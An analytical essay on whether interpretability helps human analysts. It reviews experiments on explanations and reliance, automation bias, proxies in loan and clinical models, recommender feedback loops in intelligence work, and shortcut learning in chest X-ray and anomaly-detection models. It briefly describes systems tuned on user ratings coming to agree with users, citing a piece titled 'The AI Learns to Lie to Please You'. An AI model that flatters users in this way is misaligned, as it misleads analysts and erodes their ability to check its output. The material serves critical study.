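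The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes on first use, and the habituation effect is the further change after repeated use. An explanation might slow an analyst down in her first week but help her by the third month, once she knows which kinds of reasons tend to be sound. She might just as easily become complacent. To separate the two effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that would need many more than three analysts. Some people would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. They also want to measure how people perform after losing the tool, which would show whether it had eroded their skills.

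The fraud analysts did not receive the periodic feedback they would normally get at work, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful. In interviews, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Another carefully checked every explanation and expected to work faster if they came to trust the explanations. Analysts commonly asked for reasons they could easily verify against other data.

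### Readable models and large mistakes

LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter explain models that people cannot read. Rudin's argument for readable models suggests that an analyst who could see the whole calculation would notice when it went wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

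Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. On ordinary flats the models made identical predictions after rounding, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

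People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On ordinary flats, people with any of the models made more accurate estimates than people without one, and the model alone was more accurate still.

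The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how unusual the layout was, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

Information overload seems to be the best explanation. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a short message saying that the flat had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the odd layout while making their own estimates.

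These results weaken the claim that readability by itself helps people catch errors, although an experienced estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms at once. They don't undermine Rudin's other reasons for readable models, such as being able to audit them. At the bank, a specialist with a week to examine the model could still find a faulty weight that an analyst with a minute per transfer would miss.

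### Evidence from other tasks

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

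The average shows that pairing a person with a machine doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both. But it covers so many tasks that it is a weak guide to any one of them, and most of the AI systems studied are now old.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gave each a better chance of helping the other. Teams performed better than either partner alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

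Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues examined this with 136 people identifying bird species in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). They found that incorrect explanations affected people's reliance on the AI and the accuracy of their decisions, and that expertise mattered too. Careful analysts are particularly at risk because they may check the stated reason, find it wrong and reject a correct alert.

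### Explanations from language models

More recent experiments use explanations written in ordinary prose. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested university students on two tasks and found that adding such an explanation to an AI's answer had quite different effects on each.

The first task was to choose the missing panel in picture puzzles. In an experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation as well left it almost unchanged, at 48.8%, although their confidence rose. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so it did not help them spot the AI's errors.

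A second experiment randomly divided 100 students into five groups of 20. The group without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations in words, maps highlighting parts of the picture or probabilities for each answer did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's answer alone.

The other task used questions from the American law school admission test, which ask people to analyse an argument. The researchers chose ten questions of which the AI answered six correctly, and divided 80 students into four groups:

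| Information shown | Accuracy | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This is clear evidence that an explanation can improve decisions, but these students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers. The groups were small, and the experiment had only ten questions and no group working without AI. It also tested only one model's explanations, and another model's might be less helpful.

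In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

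*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

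Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*. Participants wanted to know the reasons behind an AI's decision, with context and evidence. They were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported. The study can help teams choose what to show analysts, but it did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions. The fraud analysts also felt more confident with explanations that brought no measurable benefit, so a security team should test a less accurate system before accepting it for its explanations.

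### Does an explanation make checking cheaper?

One account of these mixed results starts from the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking an AI's answer against those of simply accepting it. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile when:

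chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a recommendation is wrong, a check would reveal half of such mistakes, and each mistake costs £400. Checking is then worth £20 on average. She won't make a phone call that costs £25 in staff time, but if an explanation directs her to an equally informative payee record, she might spend £1 looking it up.

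Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the size of the reward, all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to follow. They did little to reduce it when people could quickly solve the maze themselves.

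### Does it let the analyst verify the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation helps a person working with an AI outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze can be verified, because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of features, such as a new payee and a night-time payment, usually doesn't let an analyst verify the answer, because honest customers also pay new people at night.

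The two accounts can lead to different predictions. An explanation that is quick to read but proves nothing might encourage analysts to check a recommendation without improving their decisions, while a 40-page proof might settle the question but take too long to read. Explanations should therefore help most when they let analysts determine with little effort whether a recommendation is correct.

The fraud experiments fit both accounts. The listed features were not enough to determine whether a payment was fraudulent, and reading them took extra time. Either account can also explain why worthless explanations did no worse than genuine ones.

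The verification account does not explain the flat prices as fully. People who saw the weights could verify the model's arithmetic but not the price, so it is understandable that they gained nothing. But they also got worse at correcting a large mistake, which a lack of verification does not by itself explain. The cost account explains this better if it includes attention. People busy with the weights had less attention left for the number of bathrooms, and the message about the layout made the problem easy to notice.

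The difference between picture puzzles and law school questions also seems to support both accounts. Students could check a written argument directly against the text of a law school question, but they had to translate a written description of a puzzle into shapes and positions before they could check it. The form of the explanation can't be the only reason for the difference, though, because experts' explanations of the law school questions were also in words and did not work nearly as well as the language model's. The two tasks also used different models, so the comparison is only a loose test.

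In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The verification account would predict this, because a source gives the reader something to check besides the model's own prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results consistent with this. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. This was only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to consult the evidence.

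The verification account could become circular, because its defenders can judge whether an explanation allowed verification by whether it helped. To test the account properly, researchers would have to rate how well each explanation lets people verify the answer, and only then measure its effect on decisions.

The word "only" is also probably too strong. A list of the model's inputs can't prove that a transfer is honest, but it helps an analyst avoid counting the same fact twice. Fraud and intelligence analysts often have to decide before they can establish the true answer, so an explanation that helps them combine evidence may be more useful than the maze experiments suggest.

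## Does interpretability prevent bias?

An explanation that helps an analyst combine evidence can also help her justify what she already believed. Whether interpretability reduces bias depends partly on which of three problems "bias" refers to. The first is an error in the analyst's judgement. For example, an analyst at the fictional bank might be quicker to suspect customers born abroad than other customers, even when the evidence is the same. The second is an unfair pattern in the model, such as giving honest customers born abroad higher scores than other honest customers. The third is a feedback loop, in which the analyst's decisions become the model's training data and the model's scores strengthen her suspicion. Replacing only the analyst or only the model would not remove the bias from this loop.

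### Errors in the analyst's judgement

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an error of commission if she holds a legitimate transfer because the machine flagged it, even though the customer's file explains the payment. She makes an error of omission if she releases a suspicious transfer because the machine did not flag it. Explaining alerts can't prevent errors of omission, because the machine gives no explanation for transfers it doesn't flag.

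Organisations can also build automation bias into their procedures. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft failed, contributing to three deaths. Established practice favoured the automatic settings, so the problem went beyond a few operators who trusted the machine too much.

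Anchoring bias is relying too much on an initial piece of information. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI warning continued to influence officials despite analysts' lower estimate of the risk. A machine's score is evidence, so it should change an analyst's estimate, and that change alone doesn't indicate anchoring. But suppose she discovers that the bank has the wrong date for a payee, and correcting it lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.07. If she still puts the probability of fraud at 40% and has no other reason for suspicion, the first score has probably anchored her.

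Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support an existing belief. Hughes and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make it worse. An AI tool may return the expected answer so quickly that the analyst doesn't look for alternatives. A system trained on past military assessments may repeat them when circumstances have changed, and so overestimate or underestimate the current threat. If users give higher ratings to answers they agree with, developers who use those ratings to adjust the system will make it more likely to agree with users. These examples are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they happen in intelligence work.

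### Who follows wrong advice?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how adults respond to machine advice, using about 1,000 participants in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

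People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise AI's limits.

This is indirect evidence, because the rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The top of the scale also has few people in it, since only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The researchers didn't train anyone, so the results don't show that a short course on AI would make analysts rely on it too much. They are still a reason to test such a course before assuming it helps.

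Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, where people could check its advice against a guide, the cadets followed the AI in an estimated 8% of cases and the public in 18%.

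Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI explain the difference. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups may remain, and the cadets took the test three years later than the public.

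The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers told them the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of cases) than when they told them testing was still under way (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was sensible, but the advice was equally accurate in both cases because the researchers had made it right or wrong at random. A statement about testing can therefore increase reliance on wrong advice if it doesn't reflect how well the system performs.

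The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this. Making analysts more sceptical of machines in general could lead to more mistakes like this one.

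Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include trials in which people had been right from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers analysed 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the 1,560 or so easier trials with AI advice of any kind that the design should have produced (702 people × 5 pictures × 4/9).

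### Agreement and rationalisation

Neither aircraft experiment gave participants an explanation of the advice. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that varied explanations, conducted for DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the study, 263 civilians with no medical training decided which of two casualties to treat, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Some saw an explanation of its choice, some had to press a button to see one, and others received none.

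Participants trusted the decision-maker more when both had made the same choice. Among those who could open an explanation with the button, agreement made the odds of a higher trust rating 1.87 times as great. Smith and colleagues also concluded that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, and that explanations therefore reinforce trust more than they create it.

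Their figures don't support that second conclusion. Among people who disagreed with the choice, those who received no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of a higher rating compared with those who could open one. Among people who agreed, the odds ratio was about 0.90. If anything, explanations mattered more to people who disagreed, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish either pattern.

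The effect of agreement is better supported, although the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach resembled the participant's own, which would strengthen the measured link between agreement and trust. The dilemmas also had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was misplaced. In analytical work it easily could be, because an analyst who trusts a machine more when it agrees with her will check its output less carefully in those cases, including when both have made the same mistake.

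Explanations could add to this problem. CREST warns that people are especially good at rationalising a list of features when it fits a story they already preferred. Suppose a model flags a cargo ship and lists its low speed, a recent change of name and a stop at a small port. An analyst who suspects smuggling may decide that the ship was waiting to meet another vessel. A colleague who doubts it may decide that a new owner was saving fuel. Both stories fit the list, so it doesn't help either analyst tell which is right.

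Considering the opposite fact can expose such a rationalisation. If the first analyst would have found a high speed equally suspicious, because smugglers hurry, then the low speed is not evidence for her view. CREST bases its warning on general knowledge of how people reason, and its guidance reports no experiment with analysts. But in an experiment on loans, described below, people did rationalise a biased model's explanations.

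### Why removing an attribute leaves proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not influence a decision under the law or an organisation's policy. Deleting it from a model's data may not make the model fair, because other features, called proxies, often reveal much the same information. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of an American zip code, which can indicate race, and the length of a credit history, which can indicate age.

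Suppose the bank's analysts have long been quicker to record a doubtful transfer as fraud when the customer was born abroad. Of 10,000 past transfers, the records show 100 as fraudulent. The model uses the language of the customer's phone:

| Customer | Phone language | Transfers | Recorded frauds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | Foreign | 1,600 | 32 | 2.00% |
| Born abroad | Local | 400 | 8 | 2.00% |
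| Born in the country | Foreign | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| Born in the country | Local | 7,200 | 54 | 0.75% |

The phone's language has no link to recorded fraud once we know where the customer was born. If the bank deletes the place of birth, however, the language becomes useful to the model. The records show 38 frauds among the 2,400 transfers from phones in a foreign language, or 1.58%, and 62 among the other 7,600, or 0.82%. A model that learns these two rates gives customers born abroad an average score of:

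0.80 × 1.58% + 0.20 × 0.82% = 1.43%

The average for customers born in the country is 0.89%. The gap has shrunk from 1.25 percentage points to 0.54, so more than 40% of it remains, even though the model has no data on place of birth. With several proxies, such as language, surname and the countries a customer sends money to, the model could reproduce more of the gap.

A faithful explanation of this model would never list the place of birth. A counterfactual would also seem to show no bias, because changing the place of birth would not change the score. An analyst might see "phone in a foreign language" in the explanation but could easily read it as a sign that a criminal abroad had taken over the account. To find the bias, someone has to compare the two groups' scores, and the bank needs data on the attribute it deleted from the model to make that comparison possible.

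### An experiment with gender and women's colleges

Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice and correct such a bias. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and added an invented gender and university for each borrower. They arranged the data so that men appeared to repay on time more often than women, then trained simple models on it. One model used the borrower's gender directly, and another used the university, which was sometimes a women's college.

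The researchers analysed responses from 350 members of the American public, who each judged ten loan applicants with a model's help and then ten more. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers treated such a prediction as an acceptance and measured fairness by demographic parity:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

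A value of 1 means equal rates. The model's parity was 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. In American anti-discrimination law, a value below 0.8 counts as evidence of an adverse effect on the disadvantaged group.

Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Between the two sets, everyone with the gender model learned that its parity was too low. So did everyone with the university model, and some of these people also learned which universities were associated with women. The results were:

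| Comparison | Gender model: people noticed unfairness | Gender model: parity of decisions | University model: people noticed unfairness | University model: parity of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none | More | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Disclosure without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More, if told about the universities | No clear change |
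| Disclosure added to explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More | Higher |
| Explanations and disclosure against neither | More | No clear change | More | No clear change |

Explanations helped people notice bias when the word "gender" appeared on the chart, but not when the model used universities. With both models, explanations led people to accept fewer women, which made decisions less fair even where the explanations had helped people notice the bias.

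Disclosure improved the fairness of decisions only for people who had the university model and its explanations. With disclosure, they accepted more women, and their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who received neither explanations nor disclosure, so the disclosure seems mostly to have undone harm caused by the explanations.

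Participants' written reasons help explain why. Without explanations, some judged the universities by their own idea of prestige. With explanations, some adopted the model's view, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not been to a good college. This is the kind of rationalisation CREST warns about. Another participant, who knew the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

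The researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so people could become more accurate by following the bias. Historical records can have the same effect at a real bank if they contain past discrimination. Accuracy rose with both models in the study, so a bank that measured only accuracy would have concluded that the explanations helped.

The experiment has other limits. Disclosure always came in the second set, after participants had answered a survey about fairness, so the survey or practice may account for some of the change. Participants were not loan officers, and they judged applicants one at a time, which makes it hard to correct a difference between groups. In every condition, people working with the models made fairer decisions than the models alone, although the explanations reduced this improvement.

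According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) found that people considered a model less fair when explanations highlighted protected features. People who considered it less fair also overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. A rise in overrides therefore doesn't prove that people are correcting the bias, because an override can cancel an approval that a disadvantaged applicant deserved as well as reverse an unfair refusal.

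Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment, by Wang and others, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they no longer had the model's predictions or explanations. The participants seem to have learned the bias from the model. If analysts learn in the same way, a bank's staff may continue to make the same unfair decisions after the bank withdraws an unfair model.

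The kind of explanation may also matter. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Dodge and others in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice unfair differences. When people were shown how each feature influenced the decision, they were more confident that they understood the model and considered it fairer.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might resist a biased model better than the public would. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and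 231 to see the predictions alone.

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a systematically biased model reduced accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, or about nine when its predictions came with explanations. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

The explanations were faithful enough to reveal the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover from the decline in performance. Even if the explanations caused the difference of about two points, most of the harm remained.

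Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. In the bone density example, the clinician must recognise that the highlighted area is bone, realise that low density is a sign of old age, and conclude that the model is using age where it shouldn't. Each step takes attention that the clinician also needs for the patient. In the loan experiment, people given the gender model only had to read one word, which may be why they noticed the bias more easily.

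The study used written cases and deliberately biased models, so it does not measure how often such models harm patients, but it is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a model's bias from explanations like these. A fraud analyst has a similar task when she sees "phone in a foreign language" and must work out what else the language might indicate.

### How a feedback loop forms

The lending and medical experiments used models that did not change in response to people's decisions. Many working systems do change, and their users change too. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, examines systems that select reports for intelligence analysts without waiting for a search query. His argument has six steps:

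1. The system has to select relevant reports but cannot observe relevance directly, so it uses clicks, reading time or ratings as a substitute.
2. The analyst tends to open reports that are near the top of the list or already interest her.
3. The system treats her clicks as evidence of relevance and selects more reports of the same kind.
4. These reports influence her beliefs and interests, and therefore what she opens next.
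5. The system also uses her clicks to select reports for her colleagues, so a whole team may concentrate on one topic.
6. Analysts help decide what the service collects. They request more information on the topic that now seems most important, and the system has more reports on it to select from.

A small preference can have a large effect through such a loop. Suppose an analyst is following a shipping company that may be smuggling missile parts, and her first list contains equal numbers of reports for and against this. She opens 60% of the reports that suggest smuggling and 40% of the others. If the proportions in each new list match what she opened in the last one, then:

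odds of a smuggling report in the next list = odds in this list × 0.60/0.40

After five rounds, the odds have risen from 1:1 to about 7.6:1. Nearly nine in ten reports on her list now suggest smuggling, although the company has done nothing new and the analyst has not changed her reading habits. In practice the loop might be stronger, because the reports would also influence her beliefs, or weaker, because developers can limit such effects.

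The effect on collection is slower but may do more harm. Stray quotes Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer, on the period before the invasion of Iraq. Pillar compared the world's possible threats to a field of rocks, only some of which the intelligence services could turn over. When policymakers kept asking about the same rocks, the services produced so many reports on them that the threat underneath seemed larger than it was. Pillar blamed political pressure, but Stray argues that anything that influences where analysts look, including software, can have this effect.

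A similar loop can form in a bank's fraud department. If its model gives higher scores to customers born abroad, analysts will investigate more of their transfers and find more of the fraud among them. Fraud by other customers is more likely to escape notice. When the bank retrains the model on these results, the new data will seem to confirm the old scores.

Explaining each selection would not break the loop. "Selected because you read similar reports" could be a faithful explanation for every item on the analyst's list, and she would probably think it reasonable. The bias lies in how the lists change over weeks, which an explanation of one item does not describe.

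Stray makes an argument and reviews other people's research, but does not report an experiment with analysts. In several simulations of recommendation systems, people's reading became narrower or groups drifted apart, but the simulations were built on the assumption that people come to prefer what they have already seen. Evidence from real systems is less clear. When researchers paid people to stop using social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. Intelligence analysts, unlike most social media users, also have a professional duty to consider alternatives. The loop is a serious possibility for an intelligence service to test, but nobody has shown how strong it would be.

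### Stray's remedies

The simplest remedy is to let analysts adjust the system, for example by asking for more varied sources, a longer period or evidence against their current view. But few users of commercial systems change such settings, and people are usually unaware of their own confirmation bias, so a biased analyst may think her list is already balanced and see no reason to change it.

Developers can also make the system vary its selections automatically. Stray points out that these methods usually measure how similar the contents of documents are, not whether the selection is analytically balanced. Ten reports on ten different ships could count as varied and still all support the same hypothesis. In Heuer's method of analysing competing hypotheses, which Stray discusses, analysts instead look for evidence that would disprove each hypothesis. If they drop one merely because nobody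 has proved it, they will stop looking for evidence in its favour.

Stray's main proposal is to give the system a measure of quality that doesn't come from clicks. Commercial platforms already ask some users whether an item was worth their time. YouTube and Facebook also train models to predict how other users would answer, and use the predictions when ranking items.

An intelligence service could ask people to rate a sample of the system's output against professional standards. American services already have a scale for rating whether a report meets the Directive 203 standards described earlier. The service could use the ratings to check whether average quality is falling and to train a model that predicts the quality of new selections. Stray argues that no automated intelligence system is credible without such evaluation, but acknowledges that skilled raters are expensive and that their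 ratings would be sparse compared with clicks.

The raters would also need some independence from the loop. If they have read the same narrow selection of reports for a year, they may rate another one-sided list as thorough. It would be sensible to include raters who don't use the system and let them search the full collection for relevant reports it failed to select. Their searches would not reveal what the service had never collected, so someone would also have to check whether collection requests had neglected any hypotheses.

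### Which biases does interpretability expose?

Interpretability is most likely to expose a bias when the model uses an improper feature and the explanation names it plainly. The evidence is much less encouraging for other biases:

| Bias | Effect of explaining single outputs | A better way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Cannot reveal missed alerts, and can increase reliance on wrong output | Test analysts on cases with known machine errors |
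| Anchoring | Little direct evidence | Correct a wrong score and see whether the analyst's estimate follows |
| Confirmation bias | May worsen it by giving her material for a preferred story | Ask which facts would count against her view |
| Protected attribute in the model | Exposes it, but decisions may become less fair | Compare error rates between groups |
| Proxy in the model | Exposes it only if the reader recognises the connection | Compare error rates between groups |
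| Feedback loop | Leaves it alone | Independent ratings and random samples of unselected cases |

Comparing error rates is a form of global transparency, and it can reveal unfairness even if nobody has identified the proxy. Suppose the bank's model flags 5% of all honest transfers. A breakdown might show that it flags 9% of honest transfers by customers born abroad and 4% of those by other customers.

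The comparison depends on knowing which transfers were honest. If analysts have wrongly recorded some transfers by customers born abroad as fraud, the model's flags on those transfers will count as correct, and the gap will look smaller than it is. The bank would need reviewers who can see neither the model's score nor the customer's place of birth to recheck a sample of past cases.

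## Does interpretability make a system more reliable and robust?

Explaining a model doesn't change it, so an explanation can't make a system more reliable or robust by itself. Somebody has to use the explanation to find a fault and then fix it. This usually takes four steps:

1. An explanation reveals what the model depends on.
2. A person who knows the subject recognises that this dependence is unsound.
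3. Developers repair the model or its data.
4. A fresh test confirms that the repair worked.

Suppose investigators at the fictional bank retype the payee's name in capital letters whenever they confirm a fraud, and the bank then trains its model on these records. The model learns a shortcut, that capitals mean fraud. It will do well on old records but badly on new transfers, because those reach the model before any investigator has retyped the name.

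Each step can fail. An unfaithful explanation may leave out the capitals. Even if the explanation lists them, the analyst may decide that criminals like to type in capitals. Developers may restore the original spelling but overlook another trace of the investigators' work, such as a corrected postcode, and the retrained model may use that instead. If they then test the model on old records that contain the same trace, the results will look excellent.

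### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). But a simpler system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

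*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that when the researchers asked the doctors on the project about this rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where effective treatment meant that fewer of them died. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send asthmatics home, it would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

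The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of features, on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model was readable and no less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Its charts showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier team had missed. Caruana and colleagues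 suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. A user can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a chart.

This is strong evidence that a readable model can help people find a dangerous fault. The evidence that the repair works is weaker, because Caruana and colleagues report no test of a repaired model. In an ordinary test, a model that correctly rated asthmatics as high-risk could seem less accurate, because the asthmatics in the test records also went to intensive care. A proper test would require knowing how asthmatics fare without that care, and doctors can't ethically withhold it to find out. Deleting the asthma chart may also leave part of the pattern in place, since the model uses wheezing and chronic lung disease too.

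A model's dependence on a pattern in its data can be sound for one purpose but not another. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment. The person who checks a model's reasons therefore has to know both the subject and how the organisation will use the model.

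### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published models that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to see what they had learned. The researchers combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from journal articles and websites, so the models could use any consistent difference between the two collections as a shortcut. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

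Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Because such maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues checked them by altering the images. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers between the positive and negative images multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by almost 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

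This experiment is much stronger evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the markers changed the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues did not fix the model. They recommended collecting training images similar to those it will be used on, but also found that this is difficult. Models trained only on positive and negative X-rays from a single Spanish region also did badly on images from elsewhere.

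A shortcut can do more damage in a model that others build on. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined models that learn general features of images without task-specific labels. Developers can then train small classifiers on these features. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

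One of these models was trained on medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases) of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on X-rays from one collection, but in the other it wrongly flagged 40% of patients without COVID-19. An explanation method showed that the underlying model treated two positive X-rays as similar because both had writing on them.

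Kauffmann and colleagues also studied anomaly detection, which finds unusual cases and which fraud departments use too. A simple detector of factory defects seemed to work well, but explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to resizing software that smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were of better quality. The explanations had pointed to a weakness before it caused any failures, and the test confirmed it.

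Kauffmann and colleagues tried removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text from a general image model that relied on text too much. Such a repair could benefit every classifier built on the model, but it could also harm one that needs the text, such as a tool for reading ships' names.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it tested used shortcuts in at least some cases, each in its own way. Combining the detectors reduced the problem and improved the results. This is some of the better evidence of a successful repair, though combining models would probably not help if most of them had learned the same shortcut.

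### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

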